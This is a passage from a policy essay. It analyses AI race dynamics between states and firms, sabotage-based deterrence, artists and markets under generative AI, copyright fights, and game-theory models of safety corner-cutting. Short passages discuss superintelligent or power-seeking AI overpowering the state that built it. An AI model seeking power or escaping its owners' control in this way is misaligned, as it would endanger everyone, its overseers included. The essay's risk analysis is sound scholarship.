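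Kreps assumes that governments and rival companies can see roughly how well each other's models perform and how much computing goes into training them. But a state racing for a decisive weapon has good reason to hide both. She admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may put itself at a disadvantage. If racing replaces four years of fairly open development with two years of secret development, the uncertain period is shorter, but each side knows less during it. Her argument therefore supports openness much better than speed.

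She also expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, so she is worried about decades of uncertainty. If Aschenbrenner is right that it will arrive much sooner, moving faster would shorten the uncertainty by much less. Moving faster has another drawback if Fearon is right about countermeasures, because states would have less time to protect their nuclear forces. Fearon finds it plausible that a shorter wait would be more destabilizing, since frightened governments might panic.

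### Why a decisive prize invites an attack

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind racing and argue that they make racing a mistake. If superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, China has a strong reason to stop the project before it is finished. It could try cyberattacks, bomb data centers or, in the extreme case, use a few nuclear weapons and hope that the war stayed limited. Better security could keep China from stealing the model and erasing the American lead, but it would also make an attack more attractive.

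They consider three reasons China might not try to stop the United States, and find a problem with each. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might keep its progress secret, but data centers and their power use are hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it thinks it can still win, but then the race is close and neither country can spare time for safety. This undermines Aschenbrenner's hope of using part of a large lead to work on safety, because a large lead would make a rival desperate.

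Two governments facing a ruinous war would normally try to make a deal. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses a theory of war that Fearon published in 1995 to explain why they might fail. The state leading in AI could promise to share the benefits of superintelligence and leave its rival alone, but nobody could make it keep that promise once it had an overwhelming advantage. The rival knows this, so it may prefer to fight while it still can.

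Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. They count war among three risks of a race, along with being overtaken and losing control of the AI. But they think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They still see reasons to worry, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. If Beijing believes that an American system is about to neutralize China's nuclear deterrent, it has the same reason to strike whether or not it is right.

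The main objection to Rendall and colleagues' broader case is that a state that doesn't race could be overtaken. A state that races might still lose, but it seems more likely to lose if it doesn't race and its rival does. They reply that China doesn't yet appear to be racing to superintelligence and that an American race could provoke it to start. If they are wrong about China, the risk of being overtaken is a reason to race.

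### Sabotage as a deterrent

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI development at Meta, proposed using the threat of attack to prevent a race. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centers if necessary. States would expect this and so would not make the attempt.

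The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weak on timing. A submarine can retaliate after its country has been hit, but sabotage has to work before the superintelligence is ready, so a state must judge in advance when to act. A state that acts too early may attack an ordinary commercial project, and one that acts too late can no longer stop its rival. Vinge expected the decisive step to surprise even the researchers who took it. If he was right, a foreign intelligence service would have little hope of timing its attack well.

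Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. Corrupting one training run might delay a target with backups by only a few weeks. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes the stronger objection that deterrence fails if winning the race would be decisive. A state that expects sabotage has a reason to finish quickly, even with an unsafe system, because winning would end the threat. Threatening sabotage would work better if development were slow and visible, but a sudden decisive lead would then also be less likely. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favors mutual restraint and greater resilience over threats of preventive war.

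### Winning and losing control

A state that avoided sabotage and built superintelligence first could still lose, because, as Katzke and Futerman argue, an AI able to defeat every army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. If the decisive lead came from a sudden leap, researchers would have very little time to learn how to control the new system, and safety methods that worked on its predecessors might fail. In the 2023 survey, 40 percent of researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, though not necessarily superintelligent, would emerge by 2043.

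Even an obedient superintelligence would endanger a democracy, because the few people who controlled it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Aschenbrenner fears a foreign dictator whose robot soldiers never refuse orders, but an American president or company head could use such soldiers too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a common reply to the worry about control, which is that researchers may need very capable AI to learn how to control it, both to study and to help with the research. If so, slowing AI also slows safety work. This is a good reason not to stop all research, but it doesn't require a race. A developer that already has a capable model can study it for another year before building the next one, though in a race it would lose that year.

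Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state would not hold back. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control, while holding back carries a 20 percent chance that China builds it. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. It would hold back only if an agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent.

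They think such an agreement is possible because the states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other 0. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. A state scores 10*p* on average if it holds back, and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, if it races. Holding back is better if *p* is above 1/9, so a state needs to be only about 11 percent confident that its rival will hold back.

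This result depends on the low score of 2 for winning alone. If the score were 11, racing would earn 1 + 10*p*, which is always more than 10*p*, and the states would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. The score should be low if victory probably means war, a coup or an uncontrollable machine, but a government confident in its own engineers will score it higher. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a trust dilemma is only one of four possible outcomes in their model. When two states are nearly level and fear each other more than they fear a catastrophe, both race. Because the United States and China are only months apart, this is a serious objection to Katzke and Futerman's optimism.

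### When a state can't tell whether the lead would be decisive

No government knows whether Aschenbrenner or Fearon is right. A small chance of being dominated doesn't justify racing the way a small chance of fire justifies insurance, because racing, unlike insurance, increases other risks.

Suppose that racing lowers the chance of a rival getting to superintelligence first by 30 percentage points, but the rival can dominate only if the lead is decisive. Racing also adds 10 points to the chance of losing control of the system. A system too weak to overpower a rival is probably too weak to overpower its owner, so losing control is also a disaster only if the lead would have been decisive. Finally, racing adds 5 points to the chance of a major war whether or not the lead would be decisive, because a frightened rival may attack even if its fear is mistaken. Suppose also that domination by a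 rival, loss of control and war are equally bad.

| Chance that the lead is decisive | Domination avoided by racing | Loss of control added | War added | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 points | 1 point | 5 points | +3 points |
| 25% | 7.5 points | 2.5 points | 5 points | 0 |
| 50% | 15 points | 5 points | 5 points | −5 points |
| 100% | 30 points | 10 points | 5 points | −15 points |

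With these invented numbers, racing makes sense only if the chance of a decisive lead is above 25 percent. Racing achieves less if restraint by one state would persuade the other to slow down. If racing lowers the rival's chance of being first by only 12 percentage points instead of 30, it increases the total risk even when the lead is certain to be decisive. A government therefore needs to know how its rival would respond at least as much as how powerful superintelligence would be.

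A state can also make a rival's lead less decisive without speeding up its own AI. Fearon describes measures, such as better decoys and more secure command systems, that would help protect a nuclear deterrent against both superintelligence and ordinary hackers. A state with a secure deterrent has less to fear from coming second. These measures could also make an agreement easier, since Roussel and colleagues find that when the winner gains less, states will accept a mutual pause at a lower estimate of the harm a catastrophe would do. Fearon warns, however, that rebuilding nuclear forces would be expensive and carry dangers of its own.

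## Artistic advantage

Art is the least obvious of the three fields in which Vinge saw a competitive advantage from automation, since a novelist who finishes a year after a rival can still sell the book. This is presumably why he wrote "even artistic". Vinge didn't explain what the advantage was, but automation might let an artist work more cheaply, produce more, create new effects or make better art. Any of these might win the artist a bigger share of an audience with limited free time. A country might gain cultural influence, as when people abroad grow up watching its films and come to like the country.

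Vinge wrote most about new effects. The comic-book writers he described worried that technology would make spectacular effects ordinary, which suggests that the advantage is relative and disappears as other studios gain the same technology. A convincing flood sells tickets while only one studio can show it, but stops selling them once every studio can.

Vinge expected other creative people to run into the same trouble. He also expected automation to take over more and more skilled jobs, until truly productive work belonged to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". But he was hopeful about artists who worked closely with computers. He wrote that most computer aids for artists only saved labour, and he wanted researchers to try instead to merge the machine's graphics with the human's taste. Researchers have since tested versions of both ideas.

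### Two musicians and one audience

Suppose listeners pay 60,000 a year for music, and two musicians split the money according to how many songs each releases. A song costs 1,500 to record. Each musician releases 10 songs a year, spends 15,000, receives 30,000 and keeps 15,000.

AI then halves the cost of making a song for one of them. On the same budget she releases 20 songs, two-thirds of the total, so she receives 40,000 and keeps 25,000. The other musician receives 20,000 and keeps 5,000. He soon adopts AI too. Listeners now have twice as many songs as they did before AI, but each song earns 1,500 instead of 3,000, so each musician is back to receiving 30,000 and keeping 15,000.

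Either musician could go back to 10 songs a year and save 7,500 in costs, but would lose 10,000 in income because the rival would still be making 20. Both therefore keep making twice as much music for the same money.

The motive is even stronger when there are many competitors. If one of 100 equal musicians uses AI to double her output, her share rises from 1 percent to 1.98 percent, so her income almost doubles. Each of the other 99 loses only about 1 percent, which they may not notice. But if 99 musicians double their output this way and one refuses, his income falls by about half.

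The example assumes that the audience's spending is fixed. If the extra songs persuade listeners to spend 10 percent more, each musician ends up with 33,000 instead of 30,000, an absolute gain of 3,000. The example also assumes that listeners don't care who made the music. If a quarter of the money, 15,000, comes from people who will pay only for human work, the first musician to adopt AI gets two-thirds of the remaining 45,000, which is the same 30,000 she had before. If more than a quarter comes from such listeners, she loses money by adopting. Once she has adopted, her rival earns more by not adopting as long as such listeners provide more than a seventh of the money.

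Listeners who want to reward human musicians can do so only if they know which musicians are human. If they can't tell, their money also goes to musicians who use AI.

### Experiments with pictures and stories

In the musicians' example, AI changes only the number of works, but early studies found that it also made works more popular. Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, examined more than 4 million works on a large art-sharing site. About 5,800 of the artists were known adopters of image generators, which turn a written description into a picture. Zhou and Lee compared these artists before and after adoption with artists who hadn't adopted. Output jumped in the first two months and then settled down, with an overall gain of 25 percent. By the sixth month, the rate at which viewers marked a work as a favourite had risen from 2 percent to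 3 percent.

Newly inspired artists might both try AI and post more pictures, but Zhou and Lee ran several checks and concluded that this didn't explain the results. A bigger limitation is that favourites per view is a rate, so it can't show whether the site's audience grew or the adopters took viewers from everyone else. Without knowing that, we can't tell whether artists as a group gained anything.

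The average work by an adopter also became more like other works in both subject and style. The most unusual subjects became more unusual, but the most unusual styles became less so.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found much the same with stories in a randomized experiment. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for either one story idea or up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help. Access to up to five ideas raised novelty scores by 8.1 percent and usefulness scores by 9 percent. The usefulness score included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story.

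The gains went to the less creative writers, whom Doshi and Hauser had identified beforehand with a word test. AI brought these writers level with the most creative ones, who gained almost nothing. The tool is more of a threat than an advantage to a talented writer because it helps competitors catch up.

The stories written with AI ideas were also more similar to each other. Doshi and Hauser call this a social dilemma because each writer does better by using AI, while readers get a narrower range of stories. Readers are worse off in this respect than the listeners in the musicians' example, who at least get more songs to choose from. But the writers were not professionals, and their stories were only eight sentences long, which leaves little room for an individual voice. In a later story experiment, *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, writers who handed more of the creative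 work to AI relied less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy and crime.

Both 2024 studies used early tools, and much better ones have come out since. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, followed 31,076 creators from August 2021 to December 2023 to find out who produced the most original work. They mapped the pictures so that similar subjects were close together, and counted those on the outer boundary as the most unusual. Artists who used AI made more of these than comparable artists who didn't, but only because they made more pictures overall. Each of their pictures was less likely to be one of the unusual ones.

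Zhou and colleagues looked for a benefit from combining human and machine beyond the volume of work and found none, which gives little support to Vinge's hope of a merging of talents. His prediction about a shrinking elite is also poorly supported. Before AI, the top 10 percent of the artists who later adopted it made nearly 35 percent of the unusual works. Their share rose at first but fell to about 23 percent by the end of 2023. Among artists who never adopted AI, the top 10 percent kept a share of more than 30 percent throughout.

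The timing also shows how short a lead in art can be. Midjourney, a closed commercial product released in February 2022, had no immediate effect on the range of ideas, which began to grow faster only after Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out that October. Anyone could download and adapt that model for free, so no artist could keep it from another.

Using AI to lower the cost of making art also doesn't make the art better than skilled artists' work. In *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity*, 255 people rated images by visual artists as the most creative, followed by images by people without artistic training. AI images scored nearly as high as the untrained group's when people guided the model closely, and lowest when it had little guidance. The study tested one family of image models, so newer ones might do better.

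### Novels on Amazon

The best evidence of who gets the money comes from self-published novels, since experiments can't show this. Writers can put these novels on sale at almost no cost. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran an AI-detection program over the full text of 14,419 books on Amazon, nearly all of them self-published, and matched them to daily sales. The books came out between January 2023 and March 2026, and none disclosed whether AI had helped write them.

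Books in which more than 25 percent of the text appeared to come from AI made up 20 percent of titles but only 11.3 percent of revenue. They were least common among the best-selling 5 percent of books, where they made up 10 percent and books with no detected AI text made up 73 percent. But their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

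As in the musicians' example, the number of works grew much faster than revenue. The number of books that sold in a quarter rose 19.2-fold over the period while quarterly revenue rose 8.9-fold, so the average book earned less than half as much. This comparison exaggerates the fall because the sample includes only books released since 2023. Every book in the sample was new in the first quarter, but by 2026 many were years old and past their best sales.

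Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore also compared how much books earned from advance orders and their first 90 days on sale. Between the books of 2023 and those of 2025, revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres. It fell in seven of eight for books with no AI text, so weak AI books don't fully explain the decline. The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common. Books without AI text in that genre earned 35 percent more in 2025 than in 2023. Books without AI text also had a smaller lead over those with it in genres where more titles were in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, whose readers borrow from a shared pool.

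This fits the idea that AI books take money from human ones, but doesn't prove it. Genres differ in many ways besides AI, and fantasy might have boomed anyway. The sales data also came from a major publisher, and publishers have an interest in the answer because American courts are considering whether AI harms the market for human books.

For some writers the motive is strong. A writer using the name Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a single year and sold about 50,000 copies. That is only about 250 copies per book, but it may be a good return if each book takes an afternoon rather than months. However, of the 824 authors who tried AI and whom Chakrabarty and colleagues followed, only 311 published more per month after their first book with substantial AI text.

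Readers gained a little from the increase in new books. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, found that monthly book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025, while the average book became less popular. More than half of the 2025 releases contained AI text. This share is much higher than the one Chakrabarty and colleagues found, partly because it covers all kinds of books and only those released in 2025.

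NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) gives estimates from an earlier version of the same study. Readers' benefit would have dropped by 13 percent if the quality of books had fallen and their number had stayed the same, but it rose by about 5 percent because there were so many more books. The top 100 books in a category each month were no better than before. The improvement came further down the list, where a reader with an unusual taste might find something that nobody would previously have written.

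### Music that few people play

Streaming services divide a fixed pool of money much like the one in the example. According to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), Spotify, Apple Music and several others pay artists according to their share of all streams. Unlike in the example, payment depends on plays, and a musician who releases twice as many songs doesn't automatically get twice as many plays.

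The French streaming service Deezer has published the most data on AI-generated music. It received about 10,000 AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and more than 50,000 a day by that November, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. In June 2026 it received nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, but AI tracks got only 1 to 3 percent of streams, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI*.

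Most of those streams didn't come from people. In 2025, up to 85 percent of the streams of AI tracks on Deezer were fraudulent, compared with 8 percent across its whole catalogue, according to CelebrityAccess' *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026). If the 85 percent figure still holds, people listening to AI music account for between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all streams.

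Fraudsters can earn more money by making more songs, because bots can play any song and the plays earn a share of the royalty pool. Spreading the plays across many songs also makes them harder to spot. Vice's *How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams* describes the case of Michael Smith, who used bots and hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs to take more than $8 million from streaming services. AI gave Smith a financial advantage that had little to do with art. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, points out that every fraudulent payment leaves less for everyone else.

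Deezer's numbers probably understate how much people would listen to AI music if it were promoted like other music. Deezer leaves it out of recommendations and staff-curated playlists, which is how many listeners find new songs. Comparing streams with uploads is also unfair, because streams include decades of old favourites, and most new human songs get few plays too. AI songs do occasionally become hits. In April 2026 one made with the generator Suno reportedly reached number one on the American iTunes chart, though Simpson's *Daily deliveries keep increasing* notes that so few people now buy music there that it's unclear how many sales this took.

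### Whether audiences will pay for human work

In the musicians' example, AI stops being profitable for the first adopter if a quarter of the audience's money is reserved for human music. Surveys suggest that many people would like to reserve it. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, Wendel (2026) reports that of 9,000 people in eight countries, 80 percent wanted labels on AI music and 69 percent thought that fully AI-generated music threatened musicians' livelihoods. Sixty percent wanted to keep it out of the main charts, compared with 52 percent in an earlier Deezer survey.

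But people can't act on this preference by ear. In the earlier survey, 97 percent of listeners couldn't tell AI songs from human ones. Wendel also reports that 74 percent of streaming users believed they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while according to Deezer's data, 57 percent of people had some. If both figures described the same people, at least 31 percent would be wrong about their playlists.

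Labelling AI tracks could therefore change who profits from AI more than better music would. According to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), Deezer already tags AI tracks and has promised to add a switch by the end of 2026 that lets users exclude them from searches. Apple Music and Qobuz have started tagging, and TIDAL announced in June 2026 that it would pay no royalties on fully AI-generated music. These services are acting partly out of self-interest, because Deezer sells its detection technology to other companies and a service that pays fraudsters will upset its musicians. The number of listeners who use the switch will be better evidence of their preferences than survey answers.

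AI might even raise the value of human work. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* describes one experiment in which 789 people saw the same two paintings under different labels. The paper concludes that comparison with supposed AI art can make human art seem more creative. Portrait painters survived photography partly because a painting came to mean something that a photograph didn't. But people in an experiment can admire art without buying it, and a company that needs a picture for a brochure may not care who drew it.

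### Film studios and the people who refuse

Vinge's point about spectacle applies best to film, because effects are expensive and cheaper ones let small productions compete with large ones. In July 2025 Ted Sarandos, co-chief executive of Netflix, said that AI had helped finish a scene of a collapsing building in the Argentine series *El Eternauta* ten times faster than the usual methods, and that the series couldn't otherwise have afforded the scene. This was only one scene, and he was describing his own company's show. If he is right, AI saved the production time and money, but any studio can buy similar tools, so viewers will soon expect such effects from low-budget series too.

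Hollywood's unions have tried to limit how studios use this advantage. Writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Their contract lets writers use AI with the studio's consent, but a studio can't require it. Actors also went on strike that year and won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves. These contracts bind all the major studios, so none can gain an edge over the others by using AI in ways the contracts forbid. They don't bind producers in other countries or amateurs who make videos with AI and post them on YouTube. If audiences move to those competitors, the contracts will protect fewer jobs.

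Individual artists have less protection. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professionals whose work they had verified. Most strongly opposed generative AI and found ways to refuse it. They also described pressure from clients, bosses and colleagues to use it, and they overwhelmingly reported harm, including stress and fewer jobs. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer, so the survey can't show how common refusal is among all artists.

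This kind of refusal is one of the "customs" that Vinge thought would fail. He was right that it doesn't stop others from using AI, since a client who wants a cheap picture can generate one. But artists who abstain have so far kept most of the audience. Books without AI text still earn most of the money in the Amazon sample, and listeners still spend nearly all their time on human music. Using AI text can even hurt a publisher. In 2026 Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after an independent analysis found that AI had written much of it.

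### Copyright and the contest with China

Developers have brought art into the contest between countries mainly because they want to train their models on it. Writing for OpenAI in March, Lehane (2025) asked the White House to protect American companies' ability to train on copyrighted works. American law allows some copying without permission as fair use, depending partly on how much the new use changes the original and whether it harms the original's market. Lehane argued that Chinese developers would use the same books and films whatever American courts decided, and that if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

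Sag (2025), a law professor at Emory University, similarly recommended in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* that the government be ready to act if courts ruled against fair use for AI training. Sag also tied broad copyright exceptions to American leadership in AI.

This is Vinge's argument applied to copyright. A ban on unlicensed training would restrict developers only in the countries that enforce it, and developers elsewhere would get the better model. Lehane added that creators would gain little from a ban, because Chinese models would learn from their work anyway.

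That same month, more than 400 actors, directors and musicians, including Ben Stiller and Paul McCartney, replied with an open letter asking the White House not to weaken copyright for AI companies. They said that American arts and entertainment supported 2.3 million jobs and were a basis of the country's influence abroad. In their view, weakening copyright would give up this existing national advantage in the hope of gaining one in AI.

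Lehane's argument works best if the only choices are free training and no training, but developers can also pay. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled in a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic that training on books was fair use but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The payment settled claims over past piracy and didn't license future training, but it gives an idea of the sums involved. It is about one six-hundredth of Anthropic's $895 billion in spending commitments, which are mostly for computing.

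A company that can afford the computers to train AI can also afford many books. Licensing the whole internet would be much harder, because millions of people own small pieces of it and most have never registered their work. A small developer might also struggle with a licensing bill that Anthropic could easily pay. These two difficulties are better arguments for fair use than the claim that the AI race would be over without it, and neither depends on China.

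Other evidence suggests that copyright doesn't decide the contest. Since 2019, Japanese law has let developers train on copyrighted works in most circumstances, yet the leading developers are American and Chinese. China is mainly short of chips, and more data wouldn't relieve that shortage.

Lehane also wrote that OpenAI's training doesn't erode the commercial value of existing works. Whether that is true may decide future cases. In another ruling in June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria sided with Meta against a group of authors, but he suggested that a flood of AI books could harm the market enough to defeat a fair use defence. The plaintiffs had given him no evidence of such harm, and Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote their study partly to provide it. They also found that rare phrases found in existing books made up 45 percent of the text in the 50 top-earning AI books in their sample, compared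 with 37.7 percent in the top books without AI text. This overlap doesn't prove that a model copied any particular book, and competition from AI books doesn't break copyright law unless someone copied protected work to produce them.

Britain has had the same dispute, though it has less to gain because it has a large creative industry and no frontier developer to rival OpenAI. In December 2024 its government proposed letting developers train on any work whose owner hadn't opted out. More than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest. The House of Lords repeatedly voted to make developers disclose what they had trained on, but Parliament passed its data act in June 2025 without that requirement. OpenAI also opposed the government's proposal, and Lehane complained that letting owners opt out would create the same barriers as European Union law.

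A British case shows how hard it is for one country to control AI training. Getty Images, which sells photographs, sued Stability AI, the London company that developed Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain, and in November 2025 the High Court rejected most of its remaining claims. The case supports Vinge's argument, because a country that restricts training but lets people use models trained elsewhere gives developers a reason to train elsewhere.

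A country can avoid this by applying its rules to what companies sell, wherever they trained the model. American studios have tried to hold Chinese developers of video models to American rules. In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued the Chinese developer MiniMax in California, accusing it of letting customers generate the studios' characters. In February 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, released the video model Seedance 2.0, and users quickly made clips with Hollywood characters and actors. The studios' trade association accused ByteDance of infringement on a massive scale, and ByteDance promised stronger safeguards.

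ByteDance has a reason to heed the studios' complaint because it has a lot of business outside China to protect. A Chinese company with no foreign customers has much less reason to, but it also isn't taking many American customers from Disney or OpenAI. Disney and Universal had already sued Midjourney, an American company, over much the same thing, so the studios' complaint isn't really about China.

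### Cultural influence

Governments have long supported film and music to gain influence abroad. South Korea has promoted its pop music and television dramas for decades. A country that could make films at a tenth of the usual cost might flood the world with them, as AI authors have done with books on Amazon, but the music figures show that a large supply can attract little attention. Foreign audiences also have to like the films. Plenty of money and spectacular effects did not win a large foreign audience for China's animated film *Ne Zha 2*, which was made by thousands of people and earned about $2 billion in 2025, almost all of it in China.

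If AI can dub a drama into 30 languages in the actors' own voices, a small country can offer its programmes to people who would never read subtitles. But American studios can use the same software, and they start with more viewers. Governments that want cultural influence through AI may get more of it from chatbots than from films, since hundreds of millions of people now ask chatbots about history and politics. Whatever a country's artists do, it has the advantage in this kind of influence if its general model is the best and most widely distributed.

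Market sizes also suggest that art doesn't drive the race. Recorded music and cinema tickets each bring in around $30 billion a year worldwide. If AI developers took all of that revenue, the total of about $60 billion would be less than a third of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would need each year to recover their 2026 investment, on the assumptions used earlier. Advertising and video games, which both use a lot of pictures, are much bigger markets. But the business customers whom Anthropic and OpenAI compete for pay mainly for help with programming and office work. People who write romance novels with AI mostly use models that developers built for other purposes.

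Companies such as Suno and Midjourney are the exception, because they would have little to sell without music and pictures. They compete hard with each other, and their customers compete hard for audiences. If all of those customers gave up AI, Suno would be in serious trouble, but OpenAI and Anthropic would still have programmers as customers, and the United States and China would still have military reasons to develop AI.

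## How the value of being first turns into a race

A developer that expects a fortune from being first could still spend another year testing its models. Whether it does depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do, and their decisions depend partly on what they expect from it. In game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, an equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Two shopkeepers who both open on Sundays are in equilibrium if each would lose business by closing alone, even though both would rather that neither opened. Similarly, developers are in a race when each goes fast because the others do, and none would gain by slowing down alone.

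Models of AI races can show which assumptions lead to a race and what would have to change for it to stop. But modelers choose most of the numbers themselves, so the results don't measure how dangerous the real competition is.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

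A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If they all choose the same safety level *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − *e*. The gain is therefore 0.01 × *se*/*μ*. The loss is 0.01/*n*, because the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning and its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

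Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
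| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the danger rises with the number of teams, the enmity between them and, to the researchers' surprise, how much they know about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut safety far enough that the runner-up won't try to overtake it. Its level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the AI has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the chance is 40 percent.

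Lower enmity always reduces the danger, but adding teams or making capabilities public does not always increase it. When skill matters much more than risk-taking, more teams can make the outcome safer. With *μ* = 5, an enmity of 0.5 and teams that know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. When skill matters little and enmity is low, making capabilities public can be safer than keeping them private. With two teams and both *μ* and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent if capabilities are public and 78 percent if each team knows only its own.

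The least realistic assumption is that each team chooses its precautions once and can't react to what the others do, whereas real developers watch each other for years. Under this assumption, knowledge about a rival can help a team decide how much risk to take, but the team can't offer to be careful as long as its rival is.

### Racing at a loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt everyone may have no effect on the decision to go first. Suppose two firms could deploy an AI that earns the first of them 10 and has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each firm 100. The expected cost to each is 20. The firm that goes first can expect 10 − 20 = −10, and the other can expect −20. Both would do better if nobody deployed the AI, but each would rather go first than second. Because the expected cost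 of the catastrophe is the same for both firms, going first would still be better than going second by 10 even if the catastrophe were ten times as bad.

The paper uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms race toward an expected loss. The argument works only if each firm believes that someone will deploy the AI anyway. A firm that could prevent deployment by holding back would do so, because 0 is better than −10. The race therefore depends on the fourth premise of Vinge's argument, that someone else can and will go ahead. A firm that believes this premise acts on it even if it is false.

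Liability or sharing the prize could remove the incentive to deploy first. If the firm that deploys first must pay an extra 60 for a catastrophe it causes, its expected cost rises by 12, which is more than the prize. If the firms share the prize equally, neither gains by going first. Liability is the weaker remedy for the worst disasters, because a bankrupt company can't pay and there may be no court left to enforce payment.

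*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that firms may race even though they expect to be worse off once someone achieves AGI. In the paper's model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and more goes into speed when the same resources are spread over more firms. Beyond a critical market size, firms race despite the expected loss. Mergers, limits on resources or a cautious public developer can help in some circumstances.

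One state may race while another holds back. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, and they describe an outcome in which the leading state pauses and the other races. The leader fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard sees the pause as its chance to overtake. They also find that states race more readily when confident that superintelligence is possible. A state that doubts this has less reason to take the risk.

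### When two firms would rather go slowly

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to pace AI development so that safety work could keep up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would do this without a government making them.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety advances at a fixed speed *g*, also between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. When the more capable of the two AIs is ahead of safety, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Otherwise there is no danger. Racing means choosing speed 1. For firms that start level with safety, pacing means choosing speed *g*.

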